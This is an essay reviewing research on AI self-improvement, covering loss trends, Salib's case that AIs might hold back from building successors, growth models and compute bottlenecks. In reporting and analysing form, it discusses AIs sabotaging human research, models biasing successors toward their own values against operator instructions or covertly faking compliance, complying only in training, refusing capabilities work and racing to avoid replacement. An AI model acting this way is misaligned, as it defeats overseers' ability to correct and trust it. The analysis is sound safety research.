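OpenAI measures its models' loss on samples of its own code that it kept out of training. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

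In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, also from November, METR calculated from these figures that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown. For example, each doubling of computing power might remove 5% of the loss that better prediction could still eliminate. If that part starts at 0.40, the first doubling cuts it by 0.02, but the eleventh cuts it by only 0.012.

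Much of the sevenfold difference comes from the slow period before 2026, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier, because OpenAI was making most of its progress after pretraining.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, made the same point with figures of his own on 4 December. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

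| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower. The philosopher Toby Ord also says the shape of OpenAI's graph may be partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI has only a little text to test on.

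If the fall is real, it probably happened in more than one step. It began with GPT-5.3 and had gone much further by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model has a lower loss still. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came in between, has a loss close to the 0.819 that Microsoft reported for its own MAI-2 model on the same test. Most of the gains across a series of models can still come from one idea, as they did when developers scaled up the transformer, and OpenAI hasn't explained which methods were responsible. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing power. Automation played a smaller part, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. AI may therefore have contributed less to OpenAI's steep progress than to Anthropic's acceleration.

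### Could a jump still come?

On this evidence, self-improvement in its loosest sense is arriving gradually. AI's share of the work has grown over several generations of models, and research has sped up while people still direct it. AI could help build better AI without anyone first making a single key discovery, which counts against the strongest version of the single-discovery view, in which partial versions of a self-improving system achieve very little. This is much weaker evidence about full RSI, because AI that depends on human supervision could double the pace of research without ever being able to keep improving on its own. A single doubling also doesn't show whether further gains will come faster or slower, which depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

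Pachocki thinks a more abrupt change is plausible even without a new kind of system. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before the one with a loss of about 0.76 started solving them one after another. He suggests that something similar could happen in research on pretraining as soon as 2027. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but he notes that its researchers have sometimes missed simple insights for years. thezvi questions how much the lower loss contributed to the mathematical breakthrough, since many other things about the models were improving at the same time. Either way, steady progress on one measure coincided with sudden progress on another.

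A new design could also bring a jump that no one could predict from these measures. They all track language models, whereas Byrnes expects a brain-like system that would do little of note until shortly before it became superhuman. Faster research might bring that discovery closer, since at twice the old pace, ten years of work would take five. But METR measured that doubling on well-specified tasks, and the search for an unknown learning algorithm is among the least well-specified tasks in research.

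## Would an AI hold back from building a smarter successor?

AI systems speed up research at Anthropic because people tell them to. Many accounts of an intelligence explosion assume that a capable AI with its own goals would also improve itself without being told to. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual reason, which is that being smarter helps with almost anything you might want.

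In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AI would often have good reason not to build a smarter successor. The successor might not share its goals, and would then threaten it in the same way that smarter-than-human AI threatens people. The argument requires only that AI systems act as if they had fears and wishes, not that they really have them.

### The argument, premise by premise

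Salib's case depends on six premises:

1. An AI that can improve itself has goals, and it judges any successor by how well that successor would serve them.
2. A system can combine great ability with almost any goal, so a smarter successor might pursue a different one.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and protect itself, so a successor with a different goal could take the older AI's resources or destroy it.
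4. Making a successor share its goals is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
5. The AI will probably understand this danger before it can solve the problem.
6. AIs that want to hold back can act together to do so.

If all six are true, self-improvement probably won't begin as soon as it becomes possible. People who worry about AI already accept much of this list when humans build the smarter system. Salib's contribution is to apply it to an AI that could build one.

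### Why a copied goal can create a rival

An AI seems to have a big advantage over people in passing its goals on to a successor. Nobody can write down everything humans value, but an AI's objective function, the formula that scored it during training, is code that it could copy into its successor.

Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory, and its goal counts only the paperclips it makes itself. A successor with the same goal, word for word, would count only its own paperclips. The two would compete for the same steel, and the successor would be better at getting it. A million exact copies of the AI would compete in the same way. Salib expects goals of this kind to be common, because a system learns little from a reward it gets whenever anyone in the world makes a paperclip.

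Holding back seems less likely for language models, whose training mostly rewards good answers. A model that had learned to care whether a user's program works might not mind which system fixed it.

The AI could avoid the rivalry by tying both systems to one shared score. Salib replies that the AI may not be pursuing that score. Like the agent that ran past the coin, a system can learn a goal that only coincided with reward in training. In another experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests in a setting where chests always outnumbered keys. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest.

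The paperclip AI might similarly have learned to value bending wire. If it trains a successor on the same formula, the successor may discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. The first AI would consider this a waste of metal, even though the successor is an improvement by the formula's standard. The first AI also can't simply copy its own values into the successor, because they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

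### An earlier economic model

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which a journal published in 2026. In his model economy, any agent can take everything from a weaker one, and a paperclip AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that this AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

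In this model, an agent that switches on an AI loses control if the new AI has different interests, wants more resources than its maker and all weaker agents possess, and is stronger than its maker. A power-seeking AI would meet all three conditions. It would use everything it had to gain more power, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips instead of some, so the paperclip AI never switches it on.

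The paperclip AI does switch on research AIs, because they can't seize anything from it. They have no reason to switch on a power-seeking AI either. The paperclip AI therefore gets better at making paperclips but has to trade for its resources.

The original AI might try giving the power-seeking AI the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. Gans doubts this would work. The new AI could never be sure it had gathered enough power, and switching itself off would be irreversible, so it would probably keep going.

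Salib considers the two assumptions too strong, and his own argument doesn't use them. Gans concedes that his result fails if a single AI can learn, improve and still commit itself to its original goals, which is roughly what a stable design would let it do. He also warns, in VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, that the greater risk is a person who builds an AI to acquire power in the first place.

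### Which ability comes first?

An AI won't hold back from building a smarter successor if it doesn't see the risk, and it doesn't need to if it can already align the successor, which here means making it share the AI's own goals, whatever people think of them. Salib therefore looks at the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk, and aligning a successor.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
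|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Holds back until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
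| Align, improve, see risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

He expects easier abilities to arrive first and thinks the third row is by far the most likely. To see the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a successor's might differ. To improve itself on purpose, it also has to be an expert in machine learning. Aligning a successor is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with a particular goal. People show the same pattern. Most can follow the argument about AI risk, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

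Salib therefore predicts that once AI reaches roughly human level, progress will level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". People and AIs would then be working on equally hard problems with similar ability, so people would have a chance to finish first, though they could waste it by building superhuman AI themselves.

Salib thinks that if the high-danger orders turned out to be likely, there would usually be good news to offset the danger. An AI would learn alignment before self-improvement only if alignment were easier. People can already improve AI, so in that case they would probably solve alignment soon.

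This reasoning has a gap. An AI has to preserve a goal it already has, whereas people have to work out which goal to give it and then get the AI to adopt it. The first task could be easy even if the second is very hard. A harmful AI might then improve itself quickly while people are no closer to a safe design.

Even the low-danger rows may not be very safe. KvmanThinking (2025) suggests in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* that an AI clever enough to improve itself without losing its values might already be clever enough to take over. Salib agrees that AI could do serious harm without improving itself, for example by hacking or controlling weapons.

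### Do all improvements put goals at risk?

Salib's argument is most convincing for training a new model or retraining an old one. Other improvements carry much less risk. An AI that moves to faster chips, or to a more efficient program that it can check against the old one, should give the same answers as before, only sooner.

Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively safe kind of improvement. But he argues that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that a very large increase in speed could change the AI's values. A simulated human brain running thousands of times faster than normal would find the physical world almost frozen, and might soon have different priorities from the person it came from. The factory argument is somewhat weaker now that developers are building huge data centres, because an AI might only need access to one.

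An AI could also improve itself more gradually. David Manheim's essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* is addressed partly to future AI systems. A reply to it suggests that an AI could write itself a better curriculum, much as people educate themselves, or modify the process that created it, which it could run and partly understand. Such care would slow the AI somewhat, but a lead of a few months over less careful rivals might be enough.

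It isn't clear how much the safest improvements would achieve. An AI that refused to change its own weights would probably reach the same kind of limit as the self-modifying agents built on frozen models.

### Would an AI find alignment as hard as people do?

An AI needn't jump straight to a superintelligent successor. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that a human-level AI could start with a successor only slightly more capable than itself. Aligning that successor would be much like the problem people face now, and the AI could work much faster than they do. In a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib concedes that a system slightly smarter than people might solve alignment sooner than they would.

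The problem may also be easier for some goals than for others. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible could test a successor by counting paperclips, while one that cared about human welfare would have to check thousands of subtle judgements. If so, the AIs people want would hold back from building successors and the dangerous ones would go ahead, which is the opposite of what Salib hopes for.

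But a goal that is simple to describe may not be simple inside a neural network. The AI that loves bending wire has a simple goal, and it still can't find that goal among its parameters. It could watch how a successor behaves in tests, but people can already do that, and testing hasn't solved the problem for them.

### Would seeing the danger be enough to stop it?

An AI could understand the risk and still decide to take it. Suppose it expects to achieve 20 units of its goal by staying as it is, 100 with a faithful successor, and none with an unfaithful one. Building the successor has the higher expected value if the chance that it will be faithful is above 20%.

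Now suppose there is a 90% chance that developers will soon replace the AI with a model that does not pursue the AI's goal. Waiting is then worth only 2 units on average (10% of 20). If the AI can get its own successor running first, a 2% chance that the successor will be faithful to that goal is enough to justify the attempt.

This is a difficulty for Salib, because AI companies replace their models all the time. Manheim uses the same fact to argue that AIs should refuse to help, since they would only be building their own replacements. But refusing protects an AI only if it delays the replacement. If it doesn't, the AI may have little to lose by taking the risk of helping.

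### Could AIs hold back together?

Even if most AIs held back, one might not. A commenter called faul_sname, replying to KvmanThinking, imagines 100 AI agents, of which 99 refuse to build a successor because it wouldn't serve their goals. The hundredth builds it, either because it doesn't care about the successor's goals or because it wrongly thinks it has made them match its own. If each of 100 agents independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that they all held back would be only 0.6%. An AI that expects another to build a successor has a further reason to build one first.

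Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people. They might be able to show one another their code, and exact copies can predict each other's choices. The first AIs able to improve themselves might also be few. Anthropic already runs tens of thousands of agents at once, but agents built on the same model are likely to make similar choices, so the number of different models probably matters more than the number of agents.

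Salib suggests that AIs could go further and stop people from building anything more capable, by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. He says this might save humanity from itself. But people would then have lost control of AI research, and the AIs would have the same motive to sabotage attempts to correct their goals.

### What if developers order the work anyway?

In the discussion of KvmanThinking's question, Josh Snider expects that once AIs can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. Griffin Young, responding to Salib, thinks self-improving AI is more likely to come from people who design it to improve itself, which could make the AI's own motives irrelevant. Salib himself notes that the leading laboratories are deliberately building systems that are good at AI research.

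A model that refused to build a smarter successor would be a failed product. Manheim accepts that companies could punish refusals or keep retraining until they got a model that complied. They could also use safety methods to make a reluctant AI cooperate, since techniques for catching a model that secretly does poor work would help them get good work out of it.

Training away the refusals may not be simple. A model that can tell training from real use might learn to comply only in training. And a capable model that didn't want to help would have better options than an open refusal, such as steering researchers towards ideas that don't work.

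People have explored this in role-playing exercises. In one that readers of Manheim's essay describe, the players acting as misaligned AIs declined to build superintelligences because they didn't think they could control them. In another, an American AI stopped improving its abilities until its developers put people it trusted in charge, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress. But people were playing the AIs, so the exercises are evidence only that players find Salib's reasoning natural.

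### Do today's models have goals to protect?

Salib wrote the first version of his paper in May 2023. GPT-4 could already explain why a smarter AI might threaten a less capable one, but it wasn't very good at machine learning research. Models now do a large part of that research, and nobody has solved alignment. So far, the abilities have arrived in roughly the order he thought most likely. But progress has not plateaued, and at Anthropic it has sped up.

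This doesn't refute Salib, whose prediction concerns AIs that can improve themselves and decide whether to do it. But it suggests that understanding the danger isn't enough to make a model hold back. The model must also have goals it would protect, and current models may not have them.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another participant in the KvmanThinking discussion, asks why anyone should be so confident that such a system would strongly preserve its values. faul_sname gives an everyday example. An agent asked to speed up some code for AI chips will rearrange the operations and write tests, but it is very unlikely to investigate whether the code will help train a future competitor. Pu and colleagues note that the theorems about goal preservation concern idealised agents, so the theorems don't settle the question.

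Charlie Steiner expects that a system that kept modifying itself would eventually settle on values that it preserved, but says it could start out relatively incoherent, like a language model or a human. If so, it might become cautious only after much of the self-improvement had already happened.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence. Given influence over how a successor would be built, ordinary models left that decision to the operator 96% of the time and made the successor a continuation of themselves 4% of the time. Versions trained to identify with something a successor could share (their model family, goals or preferences) made it their own continuation 43% to 48% of the time, against the operator's instructions.

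So a fairly specific kind of training can give a model a stake in its successor. The models' behaviour is more worrying for Salib's argument, because about half the time they tried to make the successor like themselves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question about a covert version of this behaviour. It asks a model whether it would align its successor with the official specification, or with its own values while making the successor look compliant. An AI that believes it can do the latter has less reason to hold back from building a successor.

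### What a stable design would change

If Salib is right about AIs that act for themselves, the lack of a stable design slows takeoff, because an AI near human level would pause until it could make its successors keep its goals. AIs might shorten that pause by working faster than people. If alignment would take people 20 years, AIs working ten times as fast would take two. If a stable design were already available, the AI would not need to pause.

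It would do so whatever the AI's goals were. The system that runs the chemical plants and ignores the river could use the design to improve itself and keep ignoring the river. It might even copy the part of a safe design that preserves goals and leave out the part that lets people correct them. A reliable method for preserving goals could therefore be dangerous if it spread before people knew how to give AI systems acceptable goals and keep them correctable.

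Developers might instead try to build the reluctance in. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a system that refuses to help create any successor that lacks the same built-in guarantee about its behaviour, so that each generation passes the guarantee on. It concludes that this would probably be extremely difficult. The approach would also deliberately make the system's goals hard to correct, and the same technology could lock in malicious principles.

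This matters much less while developers direct the work. If models build successors when asked, they cause no delay that a stable design could remove. Even a complete refusal would have a limited effect at present. If AI makes research at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, as METR's best guess implies, then the progress made in a year with AI's current help would take about 20 months without it. If AI made research ten times as fast, a refusal would stretch a year's progress to ten years, so it would matter much more whether the AI trusted its successor.

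## How fast would self-improvement run with a stable design?

A stable design would remove one reason to pause between successors. The speed gained would depend on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how long each generation takes to build and check. Growth models from economics give rough estimates of both. This section starts from the point when AI can do all of AI research as well as people can, and measures progress from then on in doublings of software efficiency, with the number of chips held fixed.

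### A model of software progress

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given set of chips can do. If A doubles, the same data centre can run twice as many equally good AI researchers. Economists developed the standard model in the 1990s to explain growth in whole economies:

*growth rate of A = constant × (research input)^λ × A^(−β)*

λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by about 30% for a team of fixed size.

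When people do the research, growth slows unless companies keep hiring. When AI does it, the research input is the number of chips times A, so it doubles whenever A does. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there are more researchers, and by 2^(−β) because the remaining ideas are harder. Each doubling takes less time than the last if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1, and more time if they are below 1. Researchers can estimate r from past data, because r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

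Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes one month:

| β | r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.5 months | 16.7 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 16 days | 7.5 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 5 days | 4.7 months |

The long-run outcome depends on whether r exceeds 1. At 1.2, any number of doublings takes at most about 15 months in total, so in theory A becomes infinite, which never happens at 0.8. But self-improvement that starts fast can still be very fast while it is slowing down. Even at 0.8, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take less than a year and a half.

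Progress can also accelerate more or less sharply for the same r, depending on λ. If λ were 0.3 and r still 1.2, ten doublings would take 8.6 months instead of 7.5.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this is a model of a labour explosion, in which the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He thinks that makes it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

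More copies of an AI don't help with tasks it can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates gains in efficiency, which supply more AI labour, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. However much AI labour there is, those remaining tasks limit the total speed-up. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) similarly argues that AI's effect on research in general depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

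### How large is r?

The best-known estimates come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that past progress in algorithms is consistent with an r above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated how far the process would go in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They assumed that r would start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and fall as software approached its limits. They guessed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, and that reaching the limits would take 6 to 16 years at recent rates of progress.

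From many simulations, they estimated a chance of about 60% that an explosion would pack more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would pack in more than ten. A commenter worried that readers would mistake the formality of the calculation for evidence about the answer. One author conceded that the uncertainty about software's limits was much wider than the model allowed.

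The evidence on r is thin too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges include values both above and below 1, and they rely on very imperfect measures of research effort and progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop is already strong enough to keep speeding up without more people or chips. It multiplies r by two quantities: how much more research gets done when models become more capable, and how much more capable models become when software gets more efficient. Progress speeds up by itself if the product is above 1.

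They take r to be about 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. With that value, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop is about three-fifths as strong as it would have to be. They think the figure has been rising.

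That conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the table below shows the threshold recalculated for each, with their other numbers unchanged.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

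If efficiency improves tenfold a year, 9% is already enough. But the tenfold estimate covers the whole process of making a model, while the threefold one covers only pretraining, so the tenfold figure may not be comparable with the other numbers. Research inputs may also be growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would mean a lower r, unless algorithmic progress had sped up to match.

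Forethought's model considers software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds research in other sectors and the extra investment that higher output pays for. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. These extra feedback loops can make up for an r that is too low, though building chip factories and power stations takes longer than rewriting software.

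### Why generation time matters

The growth model assumes that each improvement immediately contributes to further improvement. A real AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work, and Ord shows that this delay changes the result.

If each generation of AI takes a year and squares its predecessor's score on some index of ability, a score of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This outpaces any exponential, and the doubling time shrinks towards zero. But the score never becomes infinite, because by any given date there have been only finitely many generations, each adding a finite amount. The same holds whenever generations have a minimum length, however short.

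Ord calls growth "singular" if it reaches infinity by a fixed date. For a loop that runs in separate steps, he proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- the generation times, added up for ever, come to a finite total
- ability grows without any upper limit

Generation times that keep halving meet the first condition, as do the halving doubling times described earlier. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but they don't meet it because their total grows without limit. The size of the gains matters much less, since even gains that shrink from one generation to the next are enough if they add up without limit.

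The theorem describes where growth ends up, and it can be a poor guide to speed. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. This loop never becomes singular, but if A starts at 1, it reaches 2,048 after 22 months and has 620 digits three months later. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. This loop does become singular, but only after about 100 years, the sum of its generation times. For most of that century, the supposedly less explosive first loop would be far ahead.

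Ord thinks there is probably a minimum generation time, because some steps can't become arbitrarily short. An AI can rewrite the code around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops also affect only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements first.

Ord expects progress to pass through several phases if each generation improves on the last by a constant proportion. It starts as exponential growth at human speed. The growth rate then rises as AI shortens the generations. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off near some limit on ability. In this model, only the phase in which generations are getting shorter looks like an explosion.

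Accelerating growth is therefore weak evidence that a singularity is coming. An index that rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is growing faster than any exponential, but it would never become infinite if the pattern continued. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, which would be better evidence of how far the acceleration can go.

### What a safety check costs

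Safety checks are one thing that could set a floor. Suppose the first successor takes six months to develop, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Five generations take 11.6 months, and endless generations would fit within 12. Now add a one-month safety check to each:

| Generation | Development time | Total without checks | Total with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 7 months |
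| 2 | 3 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 10.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 4 | 3 weeks | 11.3 months | 15.3 months |
| 5 | 11 days | 11.6 months | 16.6 months |
| 10 | 9 hours | 12 months | 22 months |

The check takes up a seventh of the first generation, almost three-quarters of the fifth, and practically all of the tenth. Since no generation can now take less than a month, ability can't grow to infinity in a finite time. It can still grow extremely fast. If every generation doubles the system's ability, a monthly cycle multiplies it by about 4,000 in a year.

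AI might speed up the checking too. If each check takes 10% less time than the last, five generations take 15.7 months, and all the checks together never take more than ten months. An unlimited number of generations would fit within 22 months, so the singularity comes back. To prevent that, some part of the check has to take a fixed amount of time. For example, watching how a system treats people over a week of real use takes a week, however fast the system runs.

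Checks could also get longer, because more capable systems are harder to test and small risks to a system's goals compound over many generations. If each check takes 20% longer than the last, five generations take 19.1 months. The fifth is the quickest, at just under two and a half months, and later generations take progressively longer.

The estimates so far assume that every successor passes its checks. If one in five fails, and its builders have to repeat that generation from the start, each generation needs 1.25 attempts on average. With the original one-month checks, five generations take about 20.8 months, and the minimum average time per generation rises from one month to 1.25. If half fail, five generations take about 33 months.

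In this example, checks don't save time overall, even when they catch a serious fault early. Suppose the second successor has such a fault. Without checks, people discover it only after the fifth generation and rebuild everything from the second onwards. This takes only 5.6 months because development keeps getting faster, and it brings the total to 17.3 months. With checks, they catch the fault at once and repeat the second generation, which takes four months, for a total of 20.6 months.

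The case for checking has to rest on what happens in between, when a faulty system in the unchecked run builds a successor, which builds another, and people may put all of them to use. The 17.3-month figure also depends on people eventually noticing the fault and on the faulty systems not resisting replacement.

### Three ways a stable design could help

A stable design might bring a one-time jump in A. Developers could have a backlog of promising changes that they had held back because they couldn't tell whether these would damage the system's goals. With a reliable way to tell, they could install them all at once. In the growth model, such a jump moves progress further along the same curve, so it saves only the time that the doublings it skips would have taken.

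A stable design might raise r, but only if it prevents losses that get worse as the system improves, for instance because a more complicated system is easier to break. If revisions instead spoil a fixed tenth of every year's gains, preventing that makes progress faster by a constant factor and leaves r unchanged.

A stable design might instead shorten generation time, because overseers would have less to check if the design guaranteed some properties in advance. In the example above, cutting the check from a month to a week would shorten the first generation by only about 11%, but the tenth by roughly three quarters.

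The next table compares the three, using the same model with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling that takes one month. In the last row, everything takes half as long.

| | From r = 0.8: 10 doublings | 20 doublings | From r = 1.2: 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stable design | 16.7 months | 63.9 months | 7.5 months | 11.2 months |
| Fourfold jump in A | 14.6 | 61.8 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
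| r rises by half | 7.5 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Half the generation time | 8.3 | 31.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

The fourfold jump in ability saves about two months in every case. It would matter most if software were already close to its limits, because it could then be most of the remaining gain. Raising r matters most when r starts below 1 and much improvement remains, because it turns a slowing process into an accelerating one. Once r is above 1, shortening generations helps at least as much as raising r, and it would help even more if fixed delays such as checks took up most of the time.

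A design that is merely stable could have shorter generations than a safe one, because the system could do all the checking itself at machine speed. With a safe design, people need time between generations to read the results and decide. With one doubling per generation, going from monthly to weekly checks raises the yearly gain from 12 doublings to 52. A developer that wanted the greatest speed would therefore have a reason to settle for stability.

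A stable design could also slow self-improvement. Stricter tests reject some real improvements, as the statistical Gödel machine did, and every test uses computing power that could have gone into research.

### Would experiments run short of computing power?

All these figures rest on the assumption that more AI labour is enough to speed up research. But AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and if the number of chips is fixed, they may have to wait to use them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how far labour can replace computing power.

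The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, careful thought can replace many experiments, and the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits progress however much labour there is. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold for r depends on how much computing power contributes to research. If it contributes half, r must exceed 2.

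They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute it for labour will buy much more of it per employee. The four companies did so, which gave a σ of 2.58, well into the range where labour can replace experiments.

But frontier models were growing over the same period. If researchers need to test ideas on models of nearly full size, progress depends on how many such experiments a company can afford, and the price of each one had risen faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour can't replace experiments at all. In that case, a company able to run 100 near-frontier experiments a year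 would make no more progress with a million AI researchers than with the number needed to run those experiments.

Neither number deserves much confidence. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Changing how they calculated the price of computing power moved the favourable estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. They also had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could make the unfavourable estimate badly wrong. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure for OpenAI in 2024 of about nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently.

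Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They would like companies to randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The speed may depend heavily on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. A constant advantage wouldn't prevent an eventual bottleneck, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments would keep delaying it. The transformer is a discouraging precedent because much of its advantage appeared only at large scale.

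A stable design would do little about any of this. It might save some experiments otherwise needed to repair bad revisions. But if research is limited by experiments, and safety tests use a fifth of the chips available for experiments, research slows by about a fifth.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion unlikely. He gives the example of computer chips, where keeping up the steady doubling of transistor density took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He thinks anyone who predicts decades of accelerating growth in intelligence should explain why AI research would not follow the same pattern.

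The chip example shows that ideas get harder to find, but this stops an explosion only if it pushes r below 1. Over those four decades, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times (2^4.2 ≈ 18), which gives an r of nearly 5 in the growth model. If better chips had supplied all the labour for designing the next ones, each doubling would have come sooner than the last, at least until the time needed to build factories limited the pace. For AI software, the estimates don't settle whether r is below 1.

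Thorstad also observes that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. Ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly while their computing power grew exponentially. This objection depends partly on the choice of scale. Ord notes that the usual chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and that the programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

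Changing the scale doesn't fully answer Thorstad's objection to the argument for an explosion, though, because the objection still applies to whatever ability matters for AI research. If a thousandfold gain in efficiency makes a system only slightly better at choosing what to investigate, the loop will mostly produce more researchers of about the same quality.

### Losses along the way

The growth model's treatment of extra researchers is especially optimistic. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and each further doubling would speed it up by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls that assumption implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI still expects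 that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Agents do well when they have one number to improve, such as a model's loss on a test. Building a leading model means improving many things together without making any of them worse, and he thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance.

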